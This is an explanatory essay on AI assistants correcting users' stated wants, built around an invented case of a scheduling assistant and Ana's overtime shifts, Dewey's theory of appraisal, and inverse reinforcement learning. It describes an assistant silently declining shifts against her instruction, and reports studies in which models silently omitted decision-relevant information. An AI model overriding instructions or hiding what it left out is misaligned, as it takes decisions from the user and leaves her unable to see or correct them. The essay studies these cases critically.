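# Whose Appraisal Counts When an AI System Corrects What a User Says They Want

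## What happens when an AI system corrects what a user says they want?

AI assistants, most of which run on language models, answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly act on them by booking, buying, scheduling and replying on a person's behalf. To do this well, they have to infer what the person wants, and what they infer can differ from what the person said. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want or value, often treat this gap as a technical problem of inference. It is also a problem of authority, because someone has to judge whether a want deserves acting on. The American philosopher John Dewey called this judgment appraisal, and an assistant that acts on its own reading of a person may be making it for her.

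Take an invented case. Ana has a scheduling assistant with access to her calendar, her notes and the board where her employer posts overtime. She tells it to accept every overtime shift. Over ten evenings she has accepted eight shifts, and in her notes she regrets missing dinners with friends. The assistant infers that she really wants free evenings. It could now do any of four things:

1. Comply, and accept every shift.
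2. Comply after stating a concern: mention the dinners, then accept the shifts.
3. Ask her, before accepting anything, whether she still wants every shift.
4. Silently decline shifts, so that Ana simply finds her evenings free.

An *expressed want* is what a person says, asks for or chooses at a given moment. Ana's instruction is an expressed want, as was each of the eight acceptances at the time. An *inferred want* is what a system concludes the person wants from behaviour, statements or a model of them, which here is the free evenings. A *correction* is any response by a system that treats an expressed want as mistaken, from asking about it to acting against it, so everything on the list, including the polite question, is a correction except plain compliance.

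An *override* is a correction that takes effect although the person has not accepted it. Silently declining shifts is clearly an override. Asking Ana first usually isn't, but it can become one by accident. If shifts go to whoever answers first and she doesn't see the question for two hours, she loses the shift anyway. The assistant could also override Ana openly, by declining Thursday's shift and telling her. This would still go against her instruction, but she would know about it and could object.

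An override threatens Ana's *reflective authority*, her standing to appraise her own wants, revise that appraisal and have the last word on it. She can take advice or be wrong without losing that standing.

### Four things a system may correct

Most corrections are harmless, and many are welcome. A lot depends on which part of the request the assistant treats as mistaken.

The system may be correcting only the wording. Suppose the board shows an overtime shift that starts before Ana's regular shift ends. "Every" covers that shift, but she obviously didn't mean to include it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for how its models should behave, gives the cautionary example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated errands of this sort.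 For instance, a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't mean active projects or files with no backup. The best model met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure is low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Still, nobody would defend the failures as a way of respecting the user. If Ana saw the double booking, she would agree at once that the assistant should skip it.

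The mistake may also lie in a belief behind the request. Ana wants every shift because she thinks overtime pays double, but her contract pays time and a half. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical survey of what AI systems might align with, Gabriel (2020) points out that people can express an intention clearly and still be misinformed. Here the contract settles what overtime pays. Once Ana has read it, she may want fewer shifts, or more, because each one earns less than she thought.

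The assistant may also doubt the means. Say Ana is saving for a deposit, and three Sunday shifts at the holiday rate would pay as much as six weeknight shifts. The assistant can judge the options by her own aim and only has to compare the pay, though she may still have reasons to prefer weeknights. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, includes a similar case in which a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but it should try to fix the bug the way the user wants.

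Now suppose Ana has read the board correctly, knows exactly what the shifts pay, has no quicker way to get the money, and wants every shift. The assistant still concludes that she should want her free evenings more than the shifts. Here the assistant is correcting her goal itself. This is the hard case because neither the contract nor the arithmetic is relevant to what she should want.

The assistant has a decent argument. Ana's own notes are full of the dinners, so both wants are hers, and one could describe the assistant as siding with one part of her against another. But the assistant itself ranked the dinners above the shifts, and the evidence for that ranking is thin. Ana chose the shifts eight times out of ten. Her regret shows that the dinners mattered to her, but not that they mattered more, since people often regret what they gave up for a choice they would make again. Her instruction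 is also the most recent evidence of what she wants. Perhaps she reread her notes on Sunday, thought about the rent, and decided to stop wavering. If so, the assistant is using her earlier hesitation to overrule the decision she made after considering it.

Beliefs and ends are also hard to separate, because an assistant can present a correction of an end as a correction of fact. It might tell Ana, for example, that she is wrong to think she will be glad of the money. Part of that claim is a forecast, which can be right or wrong. But Ana may well be miserable on Thursday night and pleased in June, and no forecast can establish which feeling should count.

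A real system has already done something very close to this. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Dawn that takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, infers the motives behind the behaviour, and proposes actions it could carry out. It has permission to read and write the person's calendar. For one participant, the system inferred that the time he spent cooking with friends conflicted with his research, and judged the conflict harmful. This is the reverse of Ana's case, because here the system favoured work. The participant agreed that the two competed for his time and wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?", but he then rejected the system's judgment. The researchers were able to count the episode among their system's errors, as an incorrect normative conclusion, because he saw the inference and responded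 to it.

### How assistants come to act on inferred wants

Part of the explanation lies in training on human ratings, which happens long before Ana opens the app. A raw language model only continues text. To make an assistant out of it, developers have it write two or more replies to the same request and ask people which reply is better. From many thousands of such comparisons they fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the usual version, the developers choose the scores so that they predict the raters' choices by this formula:

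P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, then raters would pick A about 73 times in 100. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. This step is a form of reinforcement learning, which Gabriel explains as an agent learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

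Nobody in this process consults Ana. The raters judge replies to other people's requests, and the reward model combines their ideas of a good reply into one number. Before the assistant knows anything about Ana, it already leans towards the kind of reply the raters tended to favour. It will lean the same way with everyone who asks for overtime, whether that means bringing up rest and friendship or cheerfully obeying.

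Developers also write rules for behaviour and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as a target that the company's public models do not yet fully meet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic want the assistant to look past the literal words. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and also to the goals behind them, the user's unstated standards, and the user's autonomy and wellbeing. Ana's autonomy is a reason to accept the shifts, but a worried reader of her notes might think her wellbeing is a reason not to. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

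OpenAI's rules let an assistant act on an inferred want in more than one way. Implicit cues, including the user's history, can override some default behaviours. An instruction also stops applying if the assistant suspects it is mistaken, and OpenAI typically wants the assistant to ignore it. This is sensible for a typo, but the word "mistaken", taken alone, would also cover a choice about how to live.

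The details about Ana come from the assistant's memory, the notes and records it keeps from earlier use. Designers disagree about how an assistant should interpret these records, and two reasonable-looking approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about Ana. A prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) instructs the model to assume that whatever a user has frequently chosen in the past is the user's preference. Under that rule, overtime on eight shifts in ten counts as Ana's preference, so the assistant should keep accepting it. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) instead uses a scoring scale that rewards looking beyond the stated preference. A creative leap to "a core, hidden user motivation" scores between 0.9 and 0.99, while a thought that merely rephrases the stated preference scores at most 0.39.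 Inferences that illogically contradict what users have said about themselves score below zero, but Ana did write about the dinners, so inferring that she wants free evenings might score very well.

A filter can help with some of this. One prompt in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has the model decide, for each earlier conversation, whether to apply or suppress the preference it reveals, and suppress any that would conflict with "the user's actual intent". This is better than applying every preference, but to use the filter on Ana, the model must already know her actual intent, which is what is in dispute.

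### Whose judgment settles it?

When the system and Ana disagree about what she should want, whose judgment settles it, and how would she know that someone had settled it?

One objection to having the assistant always comply with Ana is that her expressed want may not reflect much judgment. She may tap "accept" because the notification arrives when she is tired and the button is large. Zhao and colleagues criticize current assistants for repeating what people already do even when it runs against their needs, as when a chatbot does the homework of a student who wants to learn the subject. Their small trial gives this criticism some support. Twelve participants rated Dawn's proposals, which drew on inferred motives, at 4.60 out of 7 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals that drew only on the task at hand. They found the two equally useful in the moment. Because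 participants saw each proposal before judging it, the trial supports showing people an inferred want but provides little evidence about acting on one without showing them.

Letting the better-informed party decide would be paternalism in Ana's case, because it would interfere with her choice without her consent and for her own good. It's also doubtful that the assistant is better informed. OpenAI concedes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". One participant in the Dawn study found several of the system's statements about her skewed because it had observed her only during spring break. Ana's ten evenings of overtime could be just as unrepresentative if, say, they fell in the month before a holiday she is paying for.

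If the assistant silently declines shifts, Ana sees an empty evening, just as she would if her employer had posted none. She goes to dinner, and her notes stop mentioning regret. When the assistant next consults its records, they support its inference, partly because of its own actions. Ana might even be happier, but she would still have no occasion to say that she had wanted the money more.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes close to measuring how often assistants make such choices without telling anyone. It tested five of the smaller or cheaper current models on 100 everyday decisions, changing only what the model remembered about the user. In one condition, the user had remarked in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models wrote this into their notes in 78% to 100% of runs, often as a general trait. Of the later answers on other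 subjects that left out something the user needed for the decision, 75% to 94% gave no sign of the omission. The remark accounts for only part of the omissions, since they clearly rose for only one model compared with the same chat without the remark.

Stored preferences also led some models to choose for people. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when the question depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With the single saved line "prefers short, simple answers", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 38% of answers and GPT-6 Luna in 3%, so the effect depends on the model. For Ana, the equivalent would be an assistant that declines no shifts but stops mentioning some of them, leaving her to choose from a shorter list.

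Cahyono also tried to fix this with a one-line instruction never to leave out decision-changing information when simplifying, and to tell the user if details were missing. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers for every model, but most of the missing content was still left out. For Gemini, the share of answers lacking a critical item fell only from 68% to 58%. Disclosing an omission and restoring the content were separate problems, and they would be for Ana too. If her assistant reported "declined Thursday's shift, you seemed to want the evening free", she would know that it had overruled her, but unless she could get the shift back, its judgment would still have decided whether she worked on Thursday.

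## What did Dewey mean by appraisal, and who did he think should do it?

Suppose Ana notices her empty Thursday, works out what happened, and tells the assistant that she wants the shifts. The assistant could reply that it believes her, but that whether she should want them is a separate question. That reply is infuriating, but Dewey would have accepted the distinction. He thought wanting something never settles whether it is worth wanting. Someone has to find that out by looking into what it takes to get the thing and what comes of having it, which Dewey called appraisal. He wrote much less about who should do it.

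Dewey (1859–1952) was a pragmatist, one of a group of American philosophers who judged ideas by what follows from acting on them. He wrote about value for decades, most directly in *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, and in his short 1939 book *Theory of Valuation*.

### Prizing and appraising

In 1929 Dewey was arguing against two views of value. Some philosophers held that real values are eternal and known through reason or revelation, and that people must measure their everyday enjoyments against them. The empiricists of his day held that enjoying a thing is the same as finding value in it. Dewey agreed with the empiricists as far as he could, writing that "there is no value except where there is satisfaction." But he thought they had left no room for criticising a liking. If every liking counts equally, nobody has a reason to cultivate one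 taste and drop another, though even the empiricists wanted people to do this.

*Prizing* is Dewey's word for liking a thing, or holding it dear, before judging whether it deserves this. Elizabeth Anderson's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that prizing is largely behaviour. An infant turns towards a voice. A child jumps up and down at an ice cream cone and shouts "goody!" If the child says, more calmly, "I like ice cream", she reports that she prizes it, but she still hasn't judged it. *Appraisal* starts when someone asks whether the ice cream is worth having, given the trip to the shop or the stomach ache afterwards. McDonald, in *Dewey’s Theory of Values*, finds the same distinction in *Theory of Valuation*, where prizing is the personal side of valuing, including emotions, and appraisal rates a thing by its relations to other things. Dewey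 compared prizing to esteeming and appraisal to estimating.

Dewey's distinction between prizing and appraisal is less sharp than the terms suggest. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation*, collected passages in which enjoyment becomes appraisal unnoticed, and others in which appraisal begins only after a definite shock. Late in his career, Dewey wrote in a footnote that the two are phases of one development and that he had earlier separated them too sharply. So Ana's eight acceptances needn't have been mere prizing. She may have thought about the rent for four seconds each time, which a record of taps wouldn't show.

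Dewey also thought a person's actions were better evidence of what she prizes than her words. McDonald quotes him as measuring the value someone attaches to an end by "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means". By that measure, Ana's packing lunch the night before a shift counts for more than her saying that she wants every shift, and other people can observe it.

### The desired and the desirable

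Calling the shifts desirable is a judgment about them, not just a statement of the fact that Ana desires them. In *The Construction of Good*, Dewey wrote that the fact of desire "only raises the question of its desirability; it does not settle it". He added that only a child tries to settle the question by repeating "I want it".

Dewey drew the same distinction between the satisfying and the satisfactory. A flat may be satisfying when someone views it on a sunny afternoon. To call it satisfactory is to predict that it "will do", meaning that the heating will work in January and the tenant will still be able to pay the rent in March.

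His plainest example is food. "That thing has been eaten" reports one event, and a person can know it without knowing anything else about the thing. "That thing is edible" is a claim about what the thing does in someone's body, so a person has to know how the two interact to know whether it is true. People have eaten poisonous mushrooms and desired things that turned out just as badly, and Dewey thought both were the same kind of mistake.

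The comparison has a limit. A chemist can show that a mushroom is edible without asking anyone how they feel about mushrooms, but whether overtime is desirable for Ana seems to depend partly on how she feels about it, or would feel after a month of it.

Dewey also thought that a judgment of desirability has an authority that a report of desire lacks. He called this quality *de jure* (holding by right), as opposed to merely *de facto* (holding as a matter of fact). Judging that something is worth having gives a reason to get it, or to protect it if one already has it, whereas saying "I like this" places no demand on anyone.

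Even a long history of past likings therefore can't settle an appraisal. Dewey called past experiences "tools, not finalities". They help someone judge only after she has asked what led her to like the thing and what came of it. Applying the rule that a user prefers whatever she has frequently chosen leaves out both questions. So does treating the regret in Ana's notes as a verdict. Her eight shifts and her rueful entries about dinner are both evidence that nobody has appraised yet.

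They also conflict, which Dewey thought was normal. He held that most serious choices are between things that have each proved satisfying, and he rejected the use of a fixed ranking of values to settle them. He thought the purpose of such rankings was to avoid judging particular cases, as a built-in rule that friendship comes before money would let the assistant avoid judging Ana's.

### How an appraisal goes

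Eames quotes *Theory of Valuation* as saying that valuation happens "only when there is something the matter". While a habit works, nobody needs to appraise it. To illustrate a habit that stops working, Anderson describes a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it and keeps getting stomach aches.

She notices that the aches follow the ice cream and discovers that she is lactose intolerant. Her habit is now blocked, because she can't go on as before without getting the aches. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. These are only bare options at first, so she considers what each would involve, such as whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good. As she imagines each consequence, she finds herself liking or disliking it, and these reactions guide her choice. She settles on lactose-free ice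 cream, because it tastes just as good as the regular kind and pills would be a bother.

She now wants something different, and she can say what she likes about it and why she prefers it to the alternatives. Dewey reserved the word "desire" for wants like this, so his meaning is closer to "plan" or "purpose" than to "craving".

Then she tests her judgment by eating the ice cream. Anderson puts the hypothesis behind a value judgment roughly as "try it, you'll like it". If the aches continue, or the ice cream tastes of chalk, she was wrong and has to reconsider. Even if all goes well, the result is provisional, since a better product may appear or she may move somewhere that doesn't sell this one.

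Her judgment could have failed in two different ways. She predicted that the new ice cream would not upset her stomach, and a doctor could have predicted that better than she did. She also predicted that she would like it and wouldn't miss the old kind much. A doctor who has seen many patients switch may have useful advice about this too, but would be relying on how those patients reacted.

### Ends change along with means

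A standard objection is that all this concerns only means. The woman wanted to enjoy dessert without pain, and she found a way. Dewey seems to need an account of which final ends are worth having, unless he thinks that people's likings determine their ends and reasoning only helps them find the means.

Dewey answered that nobody has a complete end in view before knowing what it takes to get there. Anderson illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She thinks of jumping, then of bridging it with a log. The only log that reaches is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly, so the lake now looks less attractive. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She set out to work out how to reach the lake and ends up not wanting to go.

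Dewey gives the example of a man deciding how much each consideration counts when he buys a suit. The man usually cares more about durability and a low price than about style. But he needs this suit for job interviews, and if he gets the job he will have more money and perhaps different tastes. He can't rely on his old priorities, because he formed them for other occasions. He has to decide how much style matters here, with actual suits in front of him, and he may then come to care about it more than he did.

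This complicates the earlier distinction between correcting Ana's means and correcting her goal. Pay rates and dates don't determine what she should want, but they can give her reason to want something else. If she learns that the deposit will take another fourteen months of weeknight shifts, she may decide that she can live without the flat. So on Dewey's account, an assistant can raise facts relevant to her goals as well as her means.

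Some wants still have to stay fixed while the walker thinks. Anderson quotes Dewey's admission in a 1915 essay that judgment eventually meets "the brute act of holding something dear as its limit". Her fear of injury was such a limit. She could examine that fear another day, perhaps after learning to balance on logs, but she can't examine everything she cares about at once and still decide what to do about the ditch.

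### Why not leave it to the best forecaster?

Appraisals are claims about consequences, and some people forecast consequences better than others. So it seems they should also be better at appraising wants, even other people's.

Dewey himself supplies much of the support for this argument. Eames quotes him as saying that value judgments don't differ in method from the conclusions of astronomy, chemistry or biology. Nobody thinks that a person has to do her own astronomy. In *The Construction of Good*, he says that people who give up inherited standards will get guidance "very largely from the findings of the natural sciences". He also thought that habits work beneath awareness, so people can't change them by willpower alone and need psychology and sociology to find out how. An assistant with a year of Ana's calendars might well have more information about her habits than she does.

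The 1929 chapter is also vague about who does the judging. Dewey connects value with the likings "that judgment has approved", but doesn't say whose judgment. He mostly uses "we" to mean humankind.

Ana can't avoid appraisal by saying that her likings are private, because Dewey, as McDonald notes, rejected any private, introspective view of values. Eames describes an exchange with the philosopher Philip Rice in which Dewey complained that people treat an observation as individual just because it happens in one organism, "say that of John Smith". If John Smith has a toothache, for example, his dentist can know about it too.

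Four of Dewey's views count against this argument, some much more strongly than others, though he doesn't address it explicitly.

### The wearer and the shoemaker

Part of the evidence for an appraisal is how the person values the results. The ice cream eater's appraisal is confirmed only if her stomach settles and she likes what she is eating, so a forecaster who checks only her stomach hasn't fully tested the hypothesis.

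So the person has to supply evidence, but that doesn't mean she has to make the appraisal. A doctor can't diagnose a pain without asking where it hurts, but the doctor still makes the diagnosis. The better an outsider gets at predicting the person's reactions, the less often the outsider will need to ask her.

Dewey's best-known comparison concedes a good deal to experts. In 1927 he was answering people who wanted specialists to govern on the grounds that ordinary voters were ignorant. He wrote that the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Taken literally, this favours Ana's assistant, because it knows from her notes what the problem is, and the two disagree about the remedy.

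But if ends and means change together, the shoemaker can't judge the remedy alone. He could stop the pinching by making a boot that is too heavy to dance in. Whether this is a good remedy depends on how much the wearer cares about dancing, which she may not have considered until she saw the boot. He would be a better shoemaker if he asked her, but then she would be judging the remedy.

An override deprives Ana of some of this evidence. If the assistant quietly declines the shifts, she can find out how she likes free evenings but not how she would have liked the money. But as Anderson notes, people don't know the consequences of trials they haven't performed. If Ana hasn't had two weeks in a row without overtime since she took the job, her confidence that she would rather work is also untested, and the assistant has a good reason to suggest trying two weeks off overtime. Dewey's theory supports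 suggesting this experiment, but not running it on her without telling her.

### Changing what she wants

Appraisal also has to change what the person herself wants. When a habit has failed, a value judgment is supposed to help her act again by giving her a new want to act on. Suppose a doctor concludes that lactose-free ice cream is best for a patient, writes this in the patient's file and goes home, and the patient keeps eating the old kind. The doctor may be right, but the patient still has the same problem.

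This is a reason to object to silent overrides in particular. When the assistant declines shifts, it changes Ana's evenings but not her desire for the shifts. She will presumably keep asking for them, and the assistant will have to keep declining.

The requirement that Ana's wanting change is a weaker defence of her authority than it looks, because people's wants can be changed without any inquiry on their part, as advertisers routinely do. Dewey described how parents shape a child's wants by responding to some cries and not to others, and he thought that praise and blame work by making people pay attention to consequences they would otherwise ignore. If the assistant mentioned Ana's friends every time overtime came up, she might stop wanting the shifts, and the requirement would be met.

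So the change has to go through the ice cream eater's grasp of the reasons, which rules out nagging. Dewey called the result a "liking for a reason". Anderson illustrates this with the connoisseur, who, unlike a novice who likes a thing just as much, can say what in it merits the liking. Other people can still do almost all the research, since the ice cream eater can take her reasons from a leaflet. But she has to see for herself that the reasons apply to her, and come to want something different because of them.

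### Learning as part of the good

Suppose the forecaster always correctly predicts what Ana will like and can give her reasons she would accept. Is anything lost if it just arranges her life accordingly?

Dewey thought so, because he counted learning by inquiry as part of a good life and not only as a means to one. Anderson reads him as saying that a wish to skip to the end and see what is ultimately valuable is a wish to skip human life. He therefore disagrees with philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey (1922) identified the specifically moral good with learning what one's impulses and habits mean, which for him included their effects on other people and the world.

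Dewey's sharpest criticism of benefactors is in the same book. He thought the only good way to make other people happy was to help them use their abilities more freely and do things that gave their lives more meaning. To attempt it in any other way, he wrote, is "to harm them and to indulge ourselves". He scorned "soup-kitchen happiness", the pleasures one person hands to another from outside. He recommended creating conditions in which people gain control of their own abilities and can become happy "in their own fashion". Otherwise, he thought, a free person would pray to be delivered from reformers and "kind" people.

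This is the strongest of the four points because better forecasting doesn't weaken it. Even if the assistant picks the right evenings and Ana enjoys them, she has missed something if she never learns why they were right.

It still doesn't show that the missed learning outweighs everything else. People hand over decisions all the time, often sensibly, and few would want to discover the right dose of a drug by inquiry. Ana may have better things to learn than how to manage a shift calendar. The point also depends on sharing Dewey's ideal of a life of growth, which critics such as the philosopher Robert Talisse say reasonable people may reject. And it leaves experts an important job as teachers. Dewey founded a school at the University of Chicago to try out his ideas on education, so he evidently didn't think people learn best on their own.

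### What authority does to judgment

In a passage Anderson quotes from the 1932 *Ethics*, Dewey and his co-author James Tufts also argue that someone with power over others finds it hard not to think that what he wants is right as long as he can enforce it. Even a well-meaning person in that position is likely to be "isolated from the real needs of others".

Dewey wrote in 1922 that parents, priests and chiefs had supplied aims that were foreign to the people who had to live by them, and that "good" people were then mostly those who did what they were told. In 1929 he added that those who set themselves up as guardians of high ideals use the prestige to cover actions taken for "the harshest and narrowest of material ends". He had made a similar criticism of experts in 1927, arguing that as they become a class apart, they lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and acquire interests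 of their own. He thought their task was to find out the facts and make them known. The public needed the ability to judge what the findings meant for its common concerns, but not the skill to carry out the investigations.

This is an empirical claim about how people behave. Dewey mostly treats it as evident from history, and it seems broadly true. But it is more about power than expertise. It is an argument against experts who don't have to listen, and a much weaker one against an adviser who asks questions, responds and can't enforce anything.

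Dewey's concern about isolation can also apply to software. Ana's assistant is less remote than a government official because it reads her notes every day, but it sees only what she writes down. As far as anyone knows, it takes no pride in being obeyed, but the company that trained it has its own interests. Once the assistant begins declining shifts on its own, it also creates the isolation Dewey described, because Ana can't complain about offers she never saw.

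Dewey's four points make a good case against acting without Ana. They help less if she has supplied her evidence, heard the assistant's reasons, learned a good deal, and still wants every shift. Dewey never states a rule that the decision is then hers. "In their own fashion" and the free person's prayer come close, but he aimed both at reformers and their institutions, and he published very little on individuals' personal decisions. He seems to assume that the person with the problem will also be the one who acts on the answer. This is obviously true of the woman at the ditch. It is no longer obvious when something else can act for the person, so the idea that Ana has the last word is a reasonable inference from Dewey rather than something he wrote.

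### What other people contribute

Dewey wanted people to involve others in their appraisals. Anderson finds three sources of evidence in Dewey's account of moral judgment: a person's own considered desires, other people's claims on her, and their approval or disapproval of what she does. Dewey thought each source was independent and that none automatically overrides the others. When they conflict, the people involved have to work out what to do in the case at hand, and he expected such conflicts to go on forever.

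Dewey thought moral insight comes from the demands of others, not from isolated reflection. The friends Ana keeps cancelling on have a claim on her, and so does a colleague who needs overtime as badly as she does and finds none left. Her mother thinks she is working herself ill, while her manager is full of praise. Dewey would have Ana treat all of this as evidence about her want, and the colleague's claim may bind her even if honouring it does her no good.

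But each of these people could be wrong, and under Dewey's theory Ana can say so. Some complaints are unreasonable, and some disapproval only reflects old custom. Anderson argues that even regret may show only that an old habit is resisting change. Perhaps Ana regrets missing the dinners because she has eaten with the same people every Thursday since she was nineteen. She can test that by skipping a few on purpose and seeing whether she still minds.

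For the same reason, the community's verdict isn't final either. Dewey valued majority rule chiefly for the debate that has to come before a vote, in which people learn what is troubling their neighbours and the losing side gets a hearing. He wanted people to treat public policies as working hypotheses and revise them when they see the results. This depends on everyone being able to report those results, including people nobody thought to ask.

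An assistant can help by passing on what others have said, but its standing differs from theirs. A friend who complains about the dinners is making her own claim, and Ana can argue with her, apologise, or find out that the friend was never that bothered. If the assistant cites the dinners as grounds for declining a shift, it is enforcing a claim that is the friend's to make and that she may not have made.

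### Can facts about desire show what is desirable?

In 1949 the philosopher Morton White argued that Dewey was not entitled to assume, as the argument so far has, that appraisal gives a want some authority. On White's reading, Dewey calls a thing desirable if people desire it under the right conditions, above all when they know its causes and consequences. White compared this with colour. A thing is really red if it looks red to people with normal eyes in good light, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. The fact that people desire a thing under good conditions is more interesting than a passing whim, but it is still a fact about desire. It doesn't seem to explain the *de jure* quality of the desirable, that is, why anyone ought to desire it.

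Sidney Hook, who had been Dewey's student, replied that White had taken the judgment out of the situation in which people make it. Someone who asks whether a thing is desirable has a problem she must act on, and in that situation the result of her inquiry already gives her direction.

Hook's reply works well for the ice cream eater. She doesn't need an extra premise that stomach aches are bad, because she minds them, which is why she started inquiring. But her minding them then supplies what White was asking about. The appraisal gives her a reason because of something she already holds dear, as Dewey admits in his remark about the limit of judgment. So Hook explains how an appraisal can guide the person whose problem it is, but not how any person, whatever their concerns, could learn from facts about desire what is worth wanting.

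This helps Ana more than it helps the assistant. The assistant can forecast what six more months of overtime will do to her savings and her friendships, but the forecast is a reason to choose free evenings only if the friendships matter more. If the assistant gets that ranking from Ana, it is reasoning from her premises and can check them with her, but if it supplies the ranking itself, it is adding a judgement it could not have learned from forecasting.

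Marcuse, a German-born social theorist who reviewed *Theory of Valuation* while fascist governments were in power, criticized the same weakness on political grounds. He quoted Dewey's view that desires are reasonable when people form them in the light of "existing liabilities and potential resources". Marcuse pointed out that the fascists' desires could pass this test because they were well planned and took full account of the means, even though they aimed at oppression.

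Dewey's answer in the book was that people would surely reconsider some of their accepted values if they learned that those values came from a small group's interest in keeping its privileges, and that those privileges limited what everyone else could want or achieve. Marcuse replied that this wasn't obvious at all, because many people enjoy strong protection and power over an enemy, and some are glad to be free of the "burden of autonomy". Dewey was relying on a preference for liberty that he had before any testing began.

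Marcuse's objection is fair, though Dewey could say more in reply than Marcuse allows. For Dewey, other people's claims are evidence in their own right, so the victims' complaints can show that a plan has failed even when it delights the planners. But this reply works only if the complaints are counted, and the planners have already decided not to count them.

The "burden of autonomy" is a more immediate problem. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that she is sick of thinking about her evenings and wants it to plan them from now on, without explaining its choices. It does, and a year later she is still happier than before. Judged by her own satisfaction, the arrangement has worked. Dewey would object that she has stopped learning, but she might answer that she wanted to stop.

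## How does a system infer what someone really wants, and whose judgment does the inference contain?

An assistant that acts for Ana has to work out what she wants, mostly from what she has done so far, whether she plans her own evenings or hands the job over. The best-developed method for this is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

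A reward is more useful than a record of past choices because it applies to new cases. If Ana's employer posts its first Saturday shift, the assistant has no earlier Saturday choice to copy. But if it knows how much she values money and free evenings, it can make a decent guess about whether she would want the shift.

### Ana's ten evenings

To find the reward, the system needs an assumption about how people get from wants to choices. It can't assume that Ana always picks what she values more, since she accepted some shifts and turned down others that were much the same. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, and slip more when the options are close. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(α × its value), where α measures how reliable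 the person is. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she picks the best option almost every time. With two options and α set to 1, this becomes:

P(Ana accepts) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of work − value of rest))

Developers use the same formula to fit a reward model to raters' choices. Ana accepted eight shifts in ten, so the probability is 0.8, and solving for the difference gives:

value of work − value of rest = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

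The number is positive, so on this model Ana prefers work. Its size depends on α. If α were 2, an advantage of 0.69 would produce the same choices, but work has the advantage for any positive α.

Now suppose a designer thinks that some of what moves Ana isn't a preference at all. Her manager can see who accepts, and she finds it hard to say no to him. The designer adds a bias term, b, for pressure at work:

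ln(odds of accepting) = (value of work − value of rest) + b

If b is 2, the value of work minus the value of rest is 1.39 − 2, or −0.61. Under the model, Ana now really prefers rest and would accept only about 35% of shifts without the pressure, even though her behavior hasn't changed. The designer could instead decide that Ana is usually tired when the offers arrive and that tiredness makes her refuse shifts she wants. Setting b to −1 would represent this, and her inferred preference for work would rise to 2.39.

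All these models fit her ten evenings equally well. Ten evenings is also a small sample, so her true rate of acceptance may not be 80%. A year of evenings would let the assistant estimate that rate quite precisely, but would still provide no information about b.

The assistant could learn more from an experiment. Say the manager goes on leave, nobody can see who accepts, and Ana's acceptance rate drops to 35%. The assistant has then learned that his watching causes her log-odds of accepting to rise by about 2. But the experiment would give the same result whether or not that effect is a bias. If the manager also decides who gets a permanent contract, pleasing him may be one of Ana's reasons for working, and the 2 then belongs in the value of work.

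### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Ana's case is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by her reward function, which covers everything she values, and her planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes her habits and errors. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

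For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. Such a planner may be implausible, but behaviour alone can't rule it out, however much of it the observer sees. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function it can't exclude under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

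Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. White had made a similar complaint about Dewey, which Armstrong and Mindermann turn into a theorem.

A natural reply is that many theories fit any set of data, and scientists prefer the simplest. Surely it is simpler to suppose that Ana likes money and sometimes gives in to pressure than that she hates money and keeps earning it by accident.

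To check this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that Ana values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she values exactly what she does at each moment and is therefore perfectly rational. A third is that she wants the opposite of what she does and fails every time. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these add almost nothing to that.

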